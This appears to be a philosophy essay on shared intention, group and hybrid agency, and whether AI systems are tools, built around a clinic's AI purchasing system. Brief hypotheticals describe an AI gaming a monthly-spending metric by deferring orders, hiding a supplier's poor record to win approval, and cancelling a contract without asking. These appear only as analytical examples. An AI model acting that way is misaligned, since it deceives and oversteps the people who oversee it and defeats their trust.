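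Köhler applies these conditions to a supervised self-driving car. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car intends to drive to a certain address. Neither has to intend that *they* drive home for the car to do everything we want from it. The first condition doesn't hold, so the others, which refer back to it, can't hold either. Köhler concludes that supervised agency is not enough for joint action and that most AI systems won't need shared intentions, because people only require a service from them.

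Nyholm might object that Bratman's account is about equals. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) does restrict it to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers two people singing a duet or friends travelling to New York, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip led by a teacher. Nyholm's collaborations are closer to the school trip, because one party has authority over the other.

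Shapiro extends Bratman's account to such cases. Some friends who have sailed together before remember that they coordinated badly in storms and wasted time over whether to stop in Maine. For their next trip, from New York to Nova Scotia, they appoint one of themselves captain. They are still sailing together, but the captain can now settle a disagreement by giving an order. In Shapiro's account, the captain has authority over a sailor if

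- the captain intends the sailor to adopt the captain's orders as subplans and to revise any other subplans that conflict with them;
- the sailor intends to do this;
- both facts are common knowledge between them.

Köhler replies that this changes only how the subplans come to mesh. The captain and the sailor must still intend that they sail to Nova Scotia together, whereas the car and its passenger need no such shared intention. The car may come quite close to meeting the added conditions, since it adopts a new destination and changes its route when a passenger enters one. But it can follow orders this way without intending that it and the passenger do anything together.

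### Can people act together without a shared intention?

Köhler's argument depends on the premise that joint action always requires a shared intention. Shapiro himself rejects that premise because of a case about two house painters. Abel offers Baker $1,000 to do as he says, and makes Charlie the same offer. He tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker says he doesn't mind because Abel will pay him anyway. So Baker never intended that the two of them paint the house. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, Shapiro thinks they will have intentionally painted it together.

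Shapiro replaces the shared intention with a shared plan. Someone designs the plan at least partly so that the members of the group can do something together, and each member accepts it by committing to their own part and to letting the others do theirs. The members must also settle their conflicts peacefully and openly, and all this must be common knowledge. Shapiro thinks large organisations work this way, since many employees care about their pay and not about the company's success.

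Köhler answers in a note that the car need not accept a shared plan either. This reply is less convincing than his main argument, because a car that gives up control when the driver takes the wheel does something very like letting the driver do their part. However, Shapiro's example supports Nyholm less than it may seem to, because Baker and Charlie paint the house together, while Abel plans the work and pays for it. A clinic manager who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to do the job is in Abel's position. If the manager had used two AI agents, one to compare suppliers and one to place orders, those agents would be better candidates for joint action than the manager and either agent.

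In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman presents his conditions as sufficient but does not claim they are necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might play the same role. He adds that the more complicated parts of the intentions can be implicit, since people who travel together rarely think about meshing subplans. So a car that fails to meet the conditions might still act together with its passenger. But a defender of Nyholm would then have to explain what else makes them act together, and it is not enough that the passenger set the goal.

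### Using an agent as an instrument

Köhler's alternative begins with animals. Farmers use cattle to plough fields, and police officers use dogs to find drugs or guard property. These animals are minimal agents under supervision. When one of them causes harm, we already know how to think about responsibility: we ask whether the people who trained and used it took proper care. Köhler proposes to treat AI systems in the same way. Applied to the clinic, his approach would produce duties like these:

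| Who | With a police dog | With the clinic's purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer or vendor | Train the dog well enough for the job, make sure handlers can control it, and tell buyers about the risks | Test the system on purchasing tasks, provide a way to stop it, and tell buyers if it ignores records of late delivery |
| Handler or manager | Learn to use the dog, protect bystanders, and avoid tasks that carry too much risk | Learn the system's limits, restrict what it can buy, and keep a reserve of urgent supplies |

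The exact duties depend on how much control people have and on how likely and how serious the harm is. Köhler thinks it makes no difference to responsibility whether the instrument is an agent. For example, it doesn't matter whether someone exposes a bystander to a 5% chance of injury with a dog or with a partly random machine. In the bank robbery, he likewise thinks the adult is responsible because the adult uses the child as an instrument, although the child's own goals and interests make the case morally more complicated.

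This approach also lets Köhler distinguish two kinds of unpredictability. In the first, nobody can predict what a system will do. This is harmless in a chess program, but it is reckless to send such an armed robot into combat. In the second, a system is reliable but people can't rule out a harmful mistake, as with a well-trained attack dog. Users and makers may then be responsible if they knowingly took too great a risk. If the risk was small and everyone took due care, Köhler calls the harm an accident, for which nobody is or ought to be responsible.

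The absence of joint action doesn't make something an instrument, though. A taxi passenger and a driver may have separate intentions, just like the passenger and the self-driving car. The passenger wants to get home, and the driver wants to reach the address and be paid. Yet the driver is a moral agent who can be blamed for dangerous driving, so the passenger doesn't take on an owner's or a handler's duties. With a self-driving car, those duties fall on people because the car can't be responsible. Köhler's comparison with animals therefore assumes, as Nyholm does, that current AI systems are not moral agents.

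The comparison with animals also has practical limits. Köhler argues that makers and users of AI should have stricter duties than people who work with animals, because they have more control over AI and can assess its risks better. This is plausible for makers, who can test a system many times before they sell it, but doubtful for the clinic manager, who can't see how the system ranks suppliers and has less experience of its mistakes than a good handler has of a dog's. A vendor can also change an AI system with an update after selling it, whereas a breeder can't change a dog's temperament overnight after a sale. That gives the vendor a continuing duty to users, which is close to Nyholm's point about the engineers at Google.

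### When several people use or control the same system

Nyholm recognises that a privately owned car may serve more than one party. Its owner decides to go to the grocery store, but the company that built it and keeps updating it determines how it gets there. He leaves open how they should share responsibility and proposes questions to ask:

- Who is supervising and controlling the car?
- Who can start it, stop it or take over?
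- Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
- Who is in the best position to observe what it does on the road?
- Who understands, at least in outline, how it works?

He adds that ownership and people's roles matter. Köhler points out that an investigator would ask the same questions about an accident with any instrument.

In a reply to Nyholm, the philosopher Roos de Jong objects that each question may have a different answer. One person might be able to stop the car, another might be able to update it, and a third might be best placed to observe it. The owner and the programmers each have a relationship with the car, but they share no goal or chain of command, so calling the car a collaborator does not tell us how to divide responsibility between them if it crashes on the way to the shop.

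De Jong's objection also applies to the clinic. The manager can withdraw the system's access to the account, but the vendor decides when to update the system. The preference for low prices may come from the hospital group that sets the budget. The storeroom staff are the first to notice a missing delivery, and the company that trained the language model may understand the system best. These people are not a team, and some may not know that the others exist.

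Nyholm could answer that each of them bears part of the responsibility. De Jong sees two difficulties with this. Investigators may be unable to establish who contributed what, especially when different groups have written the software. Even if they succeed, the small amounts of blame each person deserves may add up to less than the harm seems to call for. John Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one is a fitting target. Some carmakers have promised to accept full responsibility for collisions their autonomous cars cause, which may settle who pays but not who deserves blame.

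Köhler's account works better for one part of this problem, because the vendor and the manager each have duties as a maker or a user of the system, whether or not they share a project. An investigator can ask whether the vendor tested the system properly without first deciding whether the two were collaborating. But tracing a fault through several companies is still difficult in practice, and the account would not satisfy someone who thinks that a serious harm calls for blame even when everyone took reasonable care.

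### Asymmetric joint action

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, suggest that some interactions with AI systems may be neither mere tool use nor properly social. They also suggest that future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, in which the person and the machine would not need the same abilities.

The model for this is what adults do with young children. A toddler who helps tidy a room probably doesn't have the elaborate intentions that Bratman describes, but it would be odd to say that the toddler is not taking part. In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, a talk on large language models (LLMs), Strasser (2024) sets out lower requirements than Bratman's. The machine must have a minimal form of agency, and the partners must be able to coordinate, which involves anticipating each other's actions, having some sense of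 commitment, and exchanging social information. In the most minimal case, only the human has the sense of commitment.

This last concession makes the category very broad. Someone who counts on an old car to start in the morning may feel something like commitment to it and be disappointed when it doesn't. An AI system must then differ from the old car in its ability to anticipate its partner and adjust to them. The comparison with children is also limited, because a toddler who helps to tidy up may want to do something with its parent, while Strasser's minimal case does not require the machine to have anything like this wish.

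Strasser and Wilby describe the asymmetry in terms of means and ends. They hold that an AI system may be better than its user at choosing means, but that it cannot choose, compare or reconsider ends. They quote Daniel Dennett, who said that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would stop being a tool and "become a colleague" once it could fully take part in giving and evaluating reasons. They note that in Bratman's view collaborators must both intend the end, and Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing AI system could do so.

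However, an agent can intend an end without having chosen it. Employees often adopt goals that their employers chose, and Shapiro's sailors may accept the captain's decision to stop in Maine without having had any view about it. If people could not intend goals that others chose for them, few would intend what they do at work. Whether an AI system can share an intention with the people who give it goals therefore depends on what it does with those goals, rather than on who chose them.

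### Could the clinic manager and the system share an intention?

In the original example, the manager gives the purchasing system a target and lets it work alone. This is much like the car case. The manager intends to use the system to lower costs, the system pursues the target, and neither needs to intend that they lower costs together.

Now suppose the system is a language-model agent that plans the savings with the manager over several days. It drafts a plan, and the manager removes a supplier that has let the clinic down before. The system asks whether "not affecting care" would allow a two-day delay for printer paper, and the manager says yes, but not for dressings. They agree that the manager will ask the nurses which glove brands they would accept and the system will prepare the orders.

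Bratman's first condition requires each of them to intend that they cut the costs. The manager may well do so. Shapiro thinks Baker lacked this intention because he did nothing when Charlie threatened to leave, and we can test the system in the same way. Suppose the manager forgets to speak to the nurses. A system that intended the joint result would try to rescue it, perhaps by sending a reminder or drafting the questions. Language-model agents can do such things, and can fit their response to what has gone wrong. But a system that intended only to complete its own task would also send a reminder, because it needs the answer. A better test would give the system a way to reach the target without the manager. If it ordered the cheaper gloves before the nurses replied, that would suggest it was pursuing the saving and not the joint plan. If it waited, it might only be following a rule about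 approval, so we would need to see how it behaved in many situations.

The second condition requires each to intend that they succeed because of the other's intention and with subplans that mesh. The system's question about delays looks like an attempt to make its subplans fit the manager's. A car also adjusts when its passenger changes the destination, but the planning agent can notice that its draft conflicts with something the manager wrote the day before and propose a solution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out, people can share an intention in Bratman's sense even if their attempts to mesh their subplans fail completely, so a late delivery would not rule out a shared intention between the manager and the system. If the system hid a supplier's poor record to get the manager's approval, that would be stronger evidence against one, much like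 secretly replacing the water with wine.

Common knowledge is hard to establish even with a written plan. Both parties can read the plan, and the system can describe what each has agreed to do. But the manager needs to know what the system is actually aiming at, and its description is only evidence of this. If the system gave price more weight than agreed in the plan, the manager would be wrong about the intention they supposedly shared. The same can happen with a human colleague, though people have much more experience judging one another's sincerity.

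Bratman's later version adds that each person's intention should persist only if the other's does. The system meets this condition if it stops when the manager cancels the project. The manager probably doesn't meet it, because they would likely keep trying to save money another way if the vendor withdrew the system. But a manager would do the same if an accountant resigned, so this does little to distinguish the system from a human subordinate.

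A planning agent therefore comes considerably closer than a car to meeting the conditions, especially in the version with a captain and a crew. Whether it meets them depends on whether it has intentions. A functionalist would look at how its internal states guide its behaviour across many situations, and could conclude that it does. Hattiangadi, who denies that language models have intentions, would say it does not, however well it planned. Köhler does not rule out that an AI system with the right functional organisation could share an intention with a person, but thought in 2020 that most systems would not need to. That remains a good description of systems that carry out orders, but it is less obviously true of a system that makes plans with its user.

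Even a system that shared an intention could still be an instrument in Köhler's sense. The adult in the bank robbery may be using the child even if the child intends that the two of them rob the bank. The manager would also still have duties of care, and planning with the system could make some excuses harder to accept. A manager who had seen a supplier's record of late deliveries and approved the order anyway could not excuse a delay by saying that the system had made the choice alone.

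## Can people and AI systems form a single agent?

A manager and an AI system that share an intention are still two agents, as are two people who cook dinner together. Some philosophers claim that a person and an AI system can instead form a hybrid agent, whose beliefs and goals belong to the combination. One argument for this is that a single person's mind can extend into equipment. Another is that organisations may already be agents with many human members, and that machines might be members too.

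### Otto's notebook

Players of the computer game *Tetris* fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in one's head takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the rotate button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press it just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers conclude from such cases in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside.

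Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition too, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. We would say that Inga believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides what he does just as Inga's memory guides her. On their view, if he had mistakenly written "51st Street", he would have believed the museum was on 51st Street, even if nothing inside his head were different.

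Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case convincing, though they are unsure whether the last is necessary. The clinic's purchasing system has only some of these features.

| Otto's notebook | The clinic's purchasing system |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Similar, if the manager consults it about every purchase |
| He can get at the information easily | Partly similar, since the manager can ask for a ranking but may not see the reasons for it |
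| He automatically accepts what he finds there | Similar only if the manager has stopped checking |
| He consciously accepted the information in the past | Different, since the system compares suppliers the manager has never considered |

A list of trusted suppliers that the manager wrote and always used would fit better. But the result would be a manager with a better memory, not a new agent. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto himself extends into the notebook, and Otto is still the one who wants to see the exhibition. They allow that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might hold some of the customer's beliefs and desires. An AI system could store some of the manager's preferences in the same way, but they would still be the manager's.

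### Hanson's extended agency

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson applies a similar idea to action. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) argues that if an action can succeed only with several participants, human or not, the agent is all of them together. So when a student finds a book in a library's online catalogue, Hanson counts the student, database, hardware and software as one agent. He would say the same of Eurotransplant, whose computer system ranks patients waiting for donor organs by compatibility, age, waiting time and distance, while keeping a balance between countries.

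Hanson thinks the whole combination is also responsible. Suppose one person lures a victim into the street and another runs the victim over with a car. Hanson agrees that only the two people knew what they were doing and were free not to do it, and he doesn't claim that the car is responsible by itself. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for running the victim over unless it happens, and it could not have happened without the car, so the people and the car are responsible together.

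The philosopher Ronald Giere had already objected to an earlier version of this argument in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*. He argued that an object's being necessary for an outcome is not enough to make it responsible for that outcome. Necessity also seems the wrong test for being part of an agent. The murder needed oxygen as much as it needed the car, but Hanson leaves out oxygen because it is always present. That is a sensible way to choose what to mention in an explanation, but it supports only the claim that the action is hybrid.

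Hanson has a better argument about computer systems that learn. Once a system and its users have influenced each other for long enough, nobody may be able to separate their contributions, so he would hold the whole responsible. He points out that we treat a person as a unit without working out what genes and upbringing each contributed. However, a person's beliefs and goals last from one action to the next. Many of Hanson's extended agencies form for a single task and then dissolve, so they have little opportunity to acquire goals that differ from those of the people in them.

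### How a group can hold a view that all its members reject

Organisations can keep the same goals for decades while their members come and go. Pettit argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that they can also hold views that every member rejects. His example is a firm whose three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A committee with an AI member can also hold a view that every member rejects.

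Suppose the clinic manager, the head nurse and an AI system have to decide whether to buy gloves from a new supplier. The clinic's rule is to switch if and only if the supplier would save at least 10%, deliver late at most 3% of the time, and have a defect rate of at most 1%. Each member estimates the three figures.

| | Saving of at least 10%? | Late at most 3% of the time? | Defects at most 1%? | Switch? |
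|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 12%: yes | 6%: no | 0.5%: yes | No |
| Head nurse | 7%: no | 2%: yes | 0.8%: yes | No |
| AI system | 13%: yes | 2%: yes | 2%: no | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

All three members oppose the switch, because each thinks the new supplier fails one condition. Yet for every condition, a majority thinks the supplier meets it. If the committee votes only on whether to switch, the clinic keeps its old supplier, even though the majority views on the three conditions together require a switch. If the committee votes on each condition and then applies the rule, the clinic switches against every member's judgement. The committee could also restore consistency by overturning one of the majority votes on the conditions.

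Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question or keep its own views consistent, but it can't be sure of doing both. He and List have shown that a rational group's view on a question cannot, in general, depend only on what its members think about that question. The problem also arises over time. If the committee had accepted the three conditions at separate meetings, it would later face a question that its own decisions had already answered. Pettit thinks that groups that reason from their past judgements have minds of their own, but no collective consciousness.

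The AI system has a lot of influence in this example because the manager and the nurse disagree about savings and late deliveries, so its estimates decide both votes. They outvote it only on defects, where they agree. If the system had put the saving at 9%, the clinic would have kept its old supplier. But a spreadsheet that produced the same three figures would have had the same influence. So a committee that includes a machine can have a view of its own without the machine being a member in the way the nurse is.

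Sceptics doubt that even human committees have minds of their own, since people who foresee the result can vote strategically. If the nurse said that the defect rate was too high, that condition would fail by two votes to one, and the clinic would keep its old supplier, as the nurse wanted. An explanation of the decision would then have to mention the nurse's aims. Evidence from courts, where judges face the same dilemma, also counts against group minds. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* compares the weight as precedent of reasons that a majority of the judges supported with that of premises that the court stated but only a minority supported. Equal weight would have suggested that the court had a mind of its own, but the study found no such discontinuity between the group's attitudes and its members'.

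### List on corporations and groups of AI agents

List treats a company as a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on organised people instead of electronics. He uses the comparison to argue that non-human agents can be more than the people behind them. A company may act on a view that none of its members holds. Designers create an AI system, but parents also help make their children who they are, and we don't normally hold parents responsible for what their children do as adults.

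He also notes that a company consists of people, so it can't act unless some of them do, whereas people usually only create an AI system, which may need little or no human input once it is running. A clinic that handed its purchasing to AI agents would combine both arrangements, because it would still consist partly of people but could place an order without any of them acting.

List sees a practical purpose in treating companies as agents. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have filled this gap in responsibility. To be held responsible, a company must be able to respond to moral reasons, but he doesn't think it matters whether it can do so only because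 its members can.

By October 2026, the comparison between group agents and AI was also being applied to "swarms" of AI agents that work together. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Matija Franklin, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked List whether these swarms showed early signs of group agency. List had already said that only suitably organised collectives, not crowds, qualify as group agents. He called group agents such as the Roman Catholic Church the first artificial agents, and said that society's long experience with them offers a template for AI, though not all of it carries over. For example, a court can strip a company of its assets, but it is less clear how a court could punish an AI system.

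Asked about swarms, List described how groups pool their judgements. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller used students' multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland to create an "aggregate student" who always gave the most common answer. This student did much better on average than the real ones. List connected the result with Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the simplest form of the theorem, if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them. For example, if three people are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784). Pooling answers from copies of one language model would probably help less, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

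But better performance is not enough for agency. The aggregate student has answers but no goals, and does nothing with the answers. A swarm that only pools solutions to a maths problem might be similar. A swarm that keeps a common plan, divides up the work and corrects departures from it would come much closer to meeting List and Pettit's three conditions.

### A functional case for hybrid agents

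*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues directly that people and AI systems can form a single agent, even if the AI is not conscious. The paper proposes three criteria:

- **Goal alignment.** The AI system's objectives reliably fit the values and goals of the people. It need not understand those values, but its basic functions must work. A car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there is not ready for a rule about protecting pedestrians.
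- **Functional complementarity.** Each side contributes something the other lacks. In a hospital, an AI system might find patterns in thousands of scans, while a doctor judges which treatment suits a patient's circumstances.
- **Stable interactivity.** The two sides keep working together over time, adapt to each other and recover from errors.

In a hybrid collective agent, the whole is an agent and so are the people in it, who can still adjust the AI and redirect the whole. The paper contrasts this with two other arrangements. Several AI programs that trade shares may each be an agent, but they have no unified goal. The cells of a human body together form an agent without being agents themselves.

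An obvious objection is "cognitive bloat". If contributing to someone's thinking were enough to be part of their mind, Google's and Wikipedia's servers would be part of the mind of a scholar who checked facts on them. The paper also describes this result as absurd. The philosopher Robert Rupert raised a similar problem about phone books, and also argued that notebooks don't behave like memory. For instance, old memories can interfere with new ones, which doesn't happen with notes.

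In reply, *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* distinguishes instrumental contributions, such as a calculator's, from constitutive ones. A component is constitutive only if the whole system cannot process information without it and it is inseparable from how the system does so. The paper also argues that Rupert's point about notebooks doesn't apply to AI, which can change in response to its users while changing how they think. For example, a radiologist learns how far to trust an AI tumour detector's confidence scores, and the detector improves with the radiologist's feedback.

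This distinction excludes the occasional web search, but it is hard to apply to anything else. We can't tell whether a component is inseparable from the system without knowing where the system ends, which is what the objection was about. Being indispensable doesn't seem to be the right test either. A scholar may be unable to work without a search engine, while a clinic could perhaps replace its purchasing software in a week.

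A further difficulty is that the paper's requirements for a hybrid agent may exclude the radiologist and the detector, its best example of mutual adaptation. A hybrid agent must have "strong equivalence", in which human and machine processes merge through continuous two-way feedback, and not just "weak equivalence", in which the outputs are comparable. According to the paper, diagnostic AI lacks strong equivalence because it can't understand a patient's emotions or background. Measuring strong equivalence is also a major challenge, as the paper acknowledges.

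A person and an AI system can also be closely coupled and still be two agents. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) compare natural, artificial and hybrid forms of cognition, and describe people paired with AI systems as "tightly-coupled but still distinctive agencies". They accept that a hybrid system's boundaries can be unclear. For instance, researchers build xenobots, tiny living machines, from animal cells with the help of AI design tools, and it is hard to say whether the system includes the researchers and the tools.

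Even if all three criteria were sound, the AI could still be a tool inside the hybrid agent because, according to the paper, the agent's human members keep control of the system's goals.

### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered values

An agent, hybrid or not, may still fail to be a moral agent. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue that hybrid agents cannot be morally responsible. They oppose Hanson and also Christian Neuhäuser, who thinks the artificial parts of a hybrid agent can bear some responsibility for what it does. Their case builds on an earlier paper about robots and groups, Hakli and Mäkelä's *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). One can reconstruct it from the two papers roughly as follows:

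1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous in the moral philosopher's sense.
2. An agent is not autonomous if its actions come from values that it did not arrange to have and cannot get rid of.
3. Engineers give robots basic goals that the robots cannot get rid of.
4. Robots are therefore not autonomous or morally responsible. If they can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either.
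5. Human groups are not autonomous either, because their members give them their purposes and control the actions through which they act.
6. Combining people with robots therefore adds no responsible agent beyond the people themselves.

The second premise comes from Alfred Mele, who illustrates it with two philosophers. Ann loves her work and does it for twelve hours a day. Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more. Their dean secretly has brainwashers instill Ann's values in Beth and remove any competing ones. Beth now works like Ann and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Although the two now think alike, Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because of how each acquired her values.

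Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers may one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. Such a robot would still have a history like Beth's. Giving it more abilities would not change that, because the engineers would have put those there too.

Robots learn, often in ways that surprise their makers, which might seem to count against Hakli and Mäkelä's view. They reply that a robot needs some goal before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a system learns by trial and error to increase a reward that someone has to define. Sebo's point that biology and upbringing shape human goals applies here too, but Hakli and Mäkelä care about the kind of influence. They imagine a mercenary, raised by a tyrannical soldier, who comes to reject his father's values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that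 a robot could abandon its basic goals like this.

The reply about upbringing leaves a problem, because people also have desires they can't get rid of, such as the desire to avoid pain. Mele doesn't require the source of a compelled value to be an agent, so evolution could be the source. Hakli and Mäkelä would need to explain why a robot's basic goals undermine its responsibility when ours do not. Their argument works better as a diagnosis of a common intuition about robots, which is how they present it, than as a final answer.

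Their premise that a group acts only through the intentional actions of its human members also fits hybrids badly. When the clinic's AI agent cancels a contract without asking, no human member performs that action. So a hybrid group is less under its members' control than an ordinary group is. But its basic purposes are easier to change than a robot's, because the people in it can change them. For example, the clinic's staff could decide that cutting costs was a mistake.

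In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox offers a less sweeping view and gives the human members a different role. A company such as Boeing can grasp that it has done wrong because its members can. If AI agents replaced many of the staff, the remaining people could still provide that grasp. But the company would be culpable for a particular action only if it could apply its moral understanding to that action, which requires people in the right positions. On this view, the clinic could be culpable for switching glove suppliers after the manager and the nurse had voted on it, but perhaps not for the system's overnight cancellation of a contract.

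Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group agent by themselves, in which case we could not ignore the machines and hold the humans responsible as a group. A company's left-handed employees don't form an agent, because as a group they have no goals and perform no actions apart from the rest of the company. They would not become one if AI systems took over all the right-handed employees' jobs.

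### Is the clinic a hybrid agent?

When a person uses equipment, the person's goals explain what both do, even if the equipment has altered those goals. A hybrid agent needs goals and judgements that belong to the whole, guide it from one decision to the next, and can sometimes override those of its members. Otto relies closely on his notebook, but the two don't form a hybrid agent because the only goals are Otto's.

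The manager and the purchasing system don't meet this standard. When their judgements conflict, they have no way to form a joint one, so either the manager overrules the system or the system goes ahead. If the manager left and the clinic had never adopted the savings target, the arrangement would give no one a reason to keep pursuing it.

The clinic with a glove committee is a better candidate for a single agent. It has a rule for making decisions, and if it keeps to its past judgements, it will act on them even when every member disagrees with them. If organisations can be agents, this clinic could be one, and the AI system would be part of it.

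Whether the AI system would be a member or equipment depends on what it did after the vote. The nurse, who lost the vote on savings, would still plan the ward's supplies around the new gloves. Similarly, an AI system that was a member and lost the vote on defects would treat the switch as settled when it placed later orders, keep checking the gloves for faults, and ask for a new vote if more than 1% were faulty. If it only supplied three estimates when asked, it would be equipment, and the clinic would be a group agent whose members were all human.

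## Why hold that today's AI systems are tools?

An AI system that only supplies estimates to a committee is easy to classify as a tool, but the clinic's purchasing system is a harder case because it cancels contracts and places orders by itself. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent new ideas. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) quotes this remark as mistaken and argues that AI is an advanced tool that should remain firmly under human control.

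The reply that AI systems are tools combines two claims. The descriptive claim is that today's systems serve purposes set by people and have none of their own. The normative claim is that developers should build AI as a tool and keep it one. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, an engineer may think that current systems are mere tools but hope to build something more than a tool, while a regulator may think that some systems already have aims of their own and want the engineer to remove those aims.

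### Purposes that come from outside

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the most direct argument for the descriptive claim. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, summarises a journal article that he published in November. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents currently act for purposes that something outside them imposes.
2. Living organisms have purposes of their own.
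3. So the purposes of AI agents and of organisms differ in kind, and for now only living things are a source of purpose.

On Shea's view, AI systems do act for purposes, but the purposes aren't their own. The clinic's system compares suppliers in order to cut costs, whereas rocks and glaciers merely cause things to happen. A system can therefore be both a tool and an agent in List and Pettit's sense, because their definition requires an agent to have goals, wherever those goals came from.

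Shea says that purposes in nature arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and that current AI systems lack this kind of origin. For him, the difference lies in how purposes arise, not in being made of cells, so AI systems could come to have purposes of their own. He already sees "tiny hints" of this.

He also thinks that an AI system can pursue goals that conflict with what people intended and still have no purposes of its own. A thermostat shows why this is plausible. If an electrician wires it badly, it may hold a room at 25°C when everyone wanted 20°C. Nobody intended 25°C, but we wouldn't say the thermostat had a purpose of its own. Similarly, suppose the clinic's vendor trains its system to keep monthly spending low, and the system learns to push orders into the following month. The vendor didn't want that, but the system is still pursuing the measure of success the vendor gave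 it.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. As Sebo pointed out, biology shapes human goals too. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Whose purposes?* that the purposes evolution produces belong to lineages (chains of reproducing organisms), not to individual organisms or their parts. If so, having evolved is not enough to give a bacterium or a person purposes of their own. Something else about the individual must give it those purposes, and a defender of Shea's argument must show that AI systems lack it.

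One candidate is the ability to form new goals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) holds that every autonomous system has goals it was given, but that an agent can also develop new ones while pursuing them. This sets the bar quite low. The clinic's system might adopt the goal of finding a second glove supplier, which nobody mentioned, but only as a way to save money. People sometimes keep a goal after the original reason for it is gone. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to love it and carry on after losing the weight. Persistence alone doesn't show this kind of attachment, though, since a printer can also keep printing after you cancel the job. The runner also weighs running against other things they care about, and will skip a party to run but not a funeral.

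### Unity of purpose

In an earlier paper, *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues that an agent needs mechanisms that keep its goals reasonably coherent. His example in *Representation and Agency*, a summary of the paper, is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends. The guest has to weigh these goals in a fairly stable way. A guest who passed up the food to impress their friends, then gorged in front of them a moment later, would undermine their own efforts.

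The point matters most to philosophers who, like List, think an agent must really have the right internal states. On Dennett's approach, an agent is automatically coherent, because we can predict its behaviour from its goals only if that behaviour forms a sensible pattern. But a system could contain real representations of goals that conflict. The clinic's system might cancel a contract on Monday to save $200, then spend $300 on a courier on Tuesday to avoid a delay. Each step makes sense given one of its instructions, but together they leave the clinic worse off.

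Language-model agents have been known for this sort of failure. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that they have intrinsic "pathologies of agency" and are not agents in the normal sense. But Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and notes that people are often incoherent too. Engineers can also improve coherence by design or training, so evidence from early 2025 is a poor guide to what later systems can do.

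Even perfect coherence wouldn't refute the tool view, because unity of purpose makes a system more of an agent without making the purposes its own. A system could pursue the clinic's savings target for years, balancing it sensibly against punctuality and quality, and all of those aims could still come from the manager.

### Do language models set their own norms?

Another argument starts from Barandiaran's definition of agency, which a bacterium meets. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this definition to ChatGPT in *Transforming Agency*. They hold that an autonomous agent must meet three conditions, and that language models fail two of them and partly fail the third.

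- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism makes the parts it consists of, including the membrane around it. People build and maintain ChatGPT, and it is unclear whether "it" refers to the text being processed, the trained network or the hardware.
- **Normativity.** The system's own existence determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, because one keeps it going and the other destroys it. ChatGPT risks nothing by answering badly. Its developers chose the measure of error that they used to train it.
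- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. The bacterium swims towards sugar, while ChatGPT waits for a prompt. A hospital patient shows why normativity isn't enough by itself: the nurse's care serves the patient's needs, but the patient isn't the one acting.

For Barandiaran and Almendros, metabolism is not the only possible basis for agency. A person also has a psychological identity, made up of habits that sustain one another, and this identity gives rise to norms that go beyond survival. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to write a sentence well because being a good philosopher is part of who they are.

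They argue that ChatGPT's text seems so purposeful because people with purposes wrote the texts it learned from, and because further training keeps its output within bounds that people find acceptable. They call its output "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bounded", but not purposeful.

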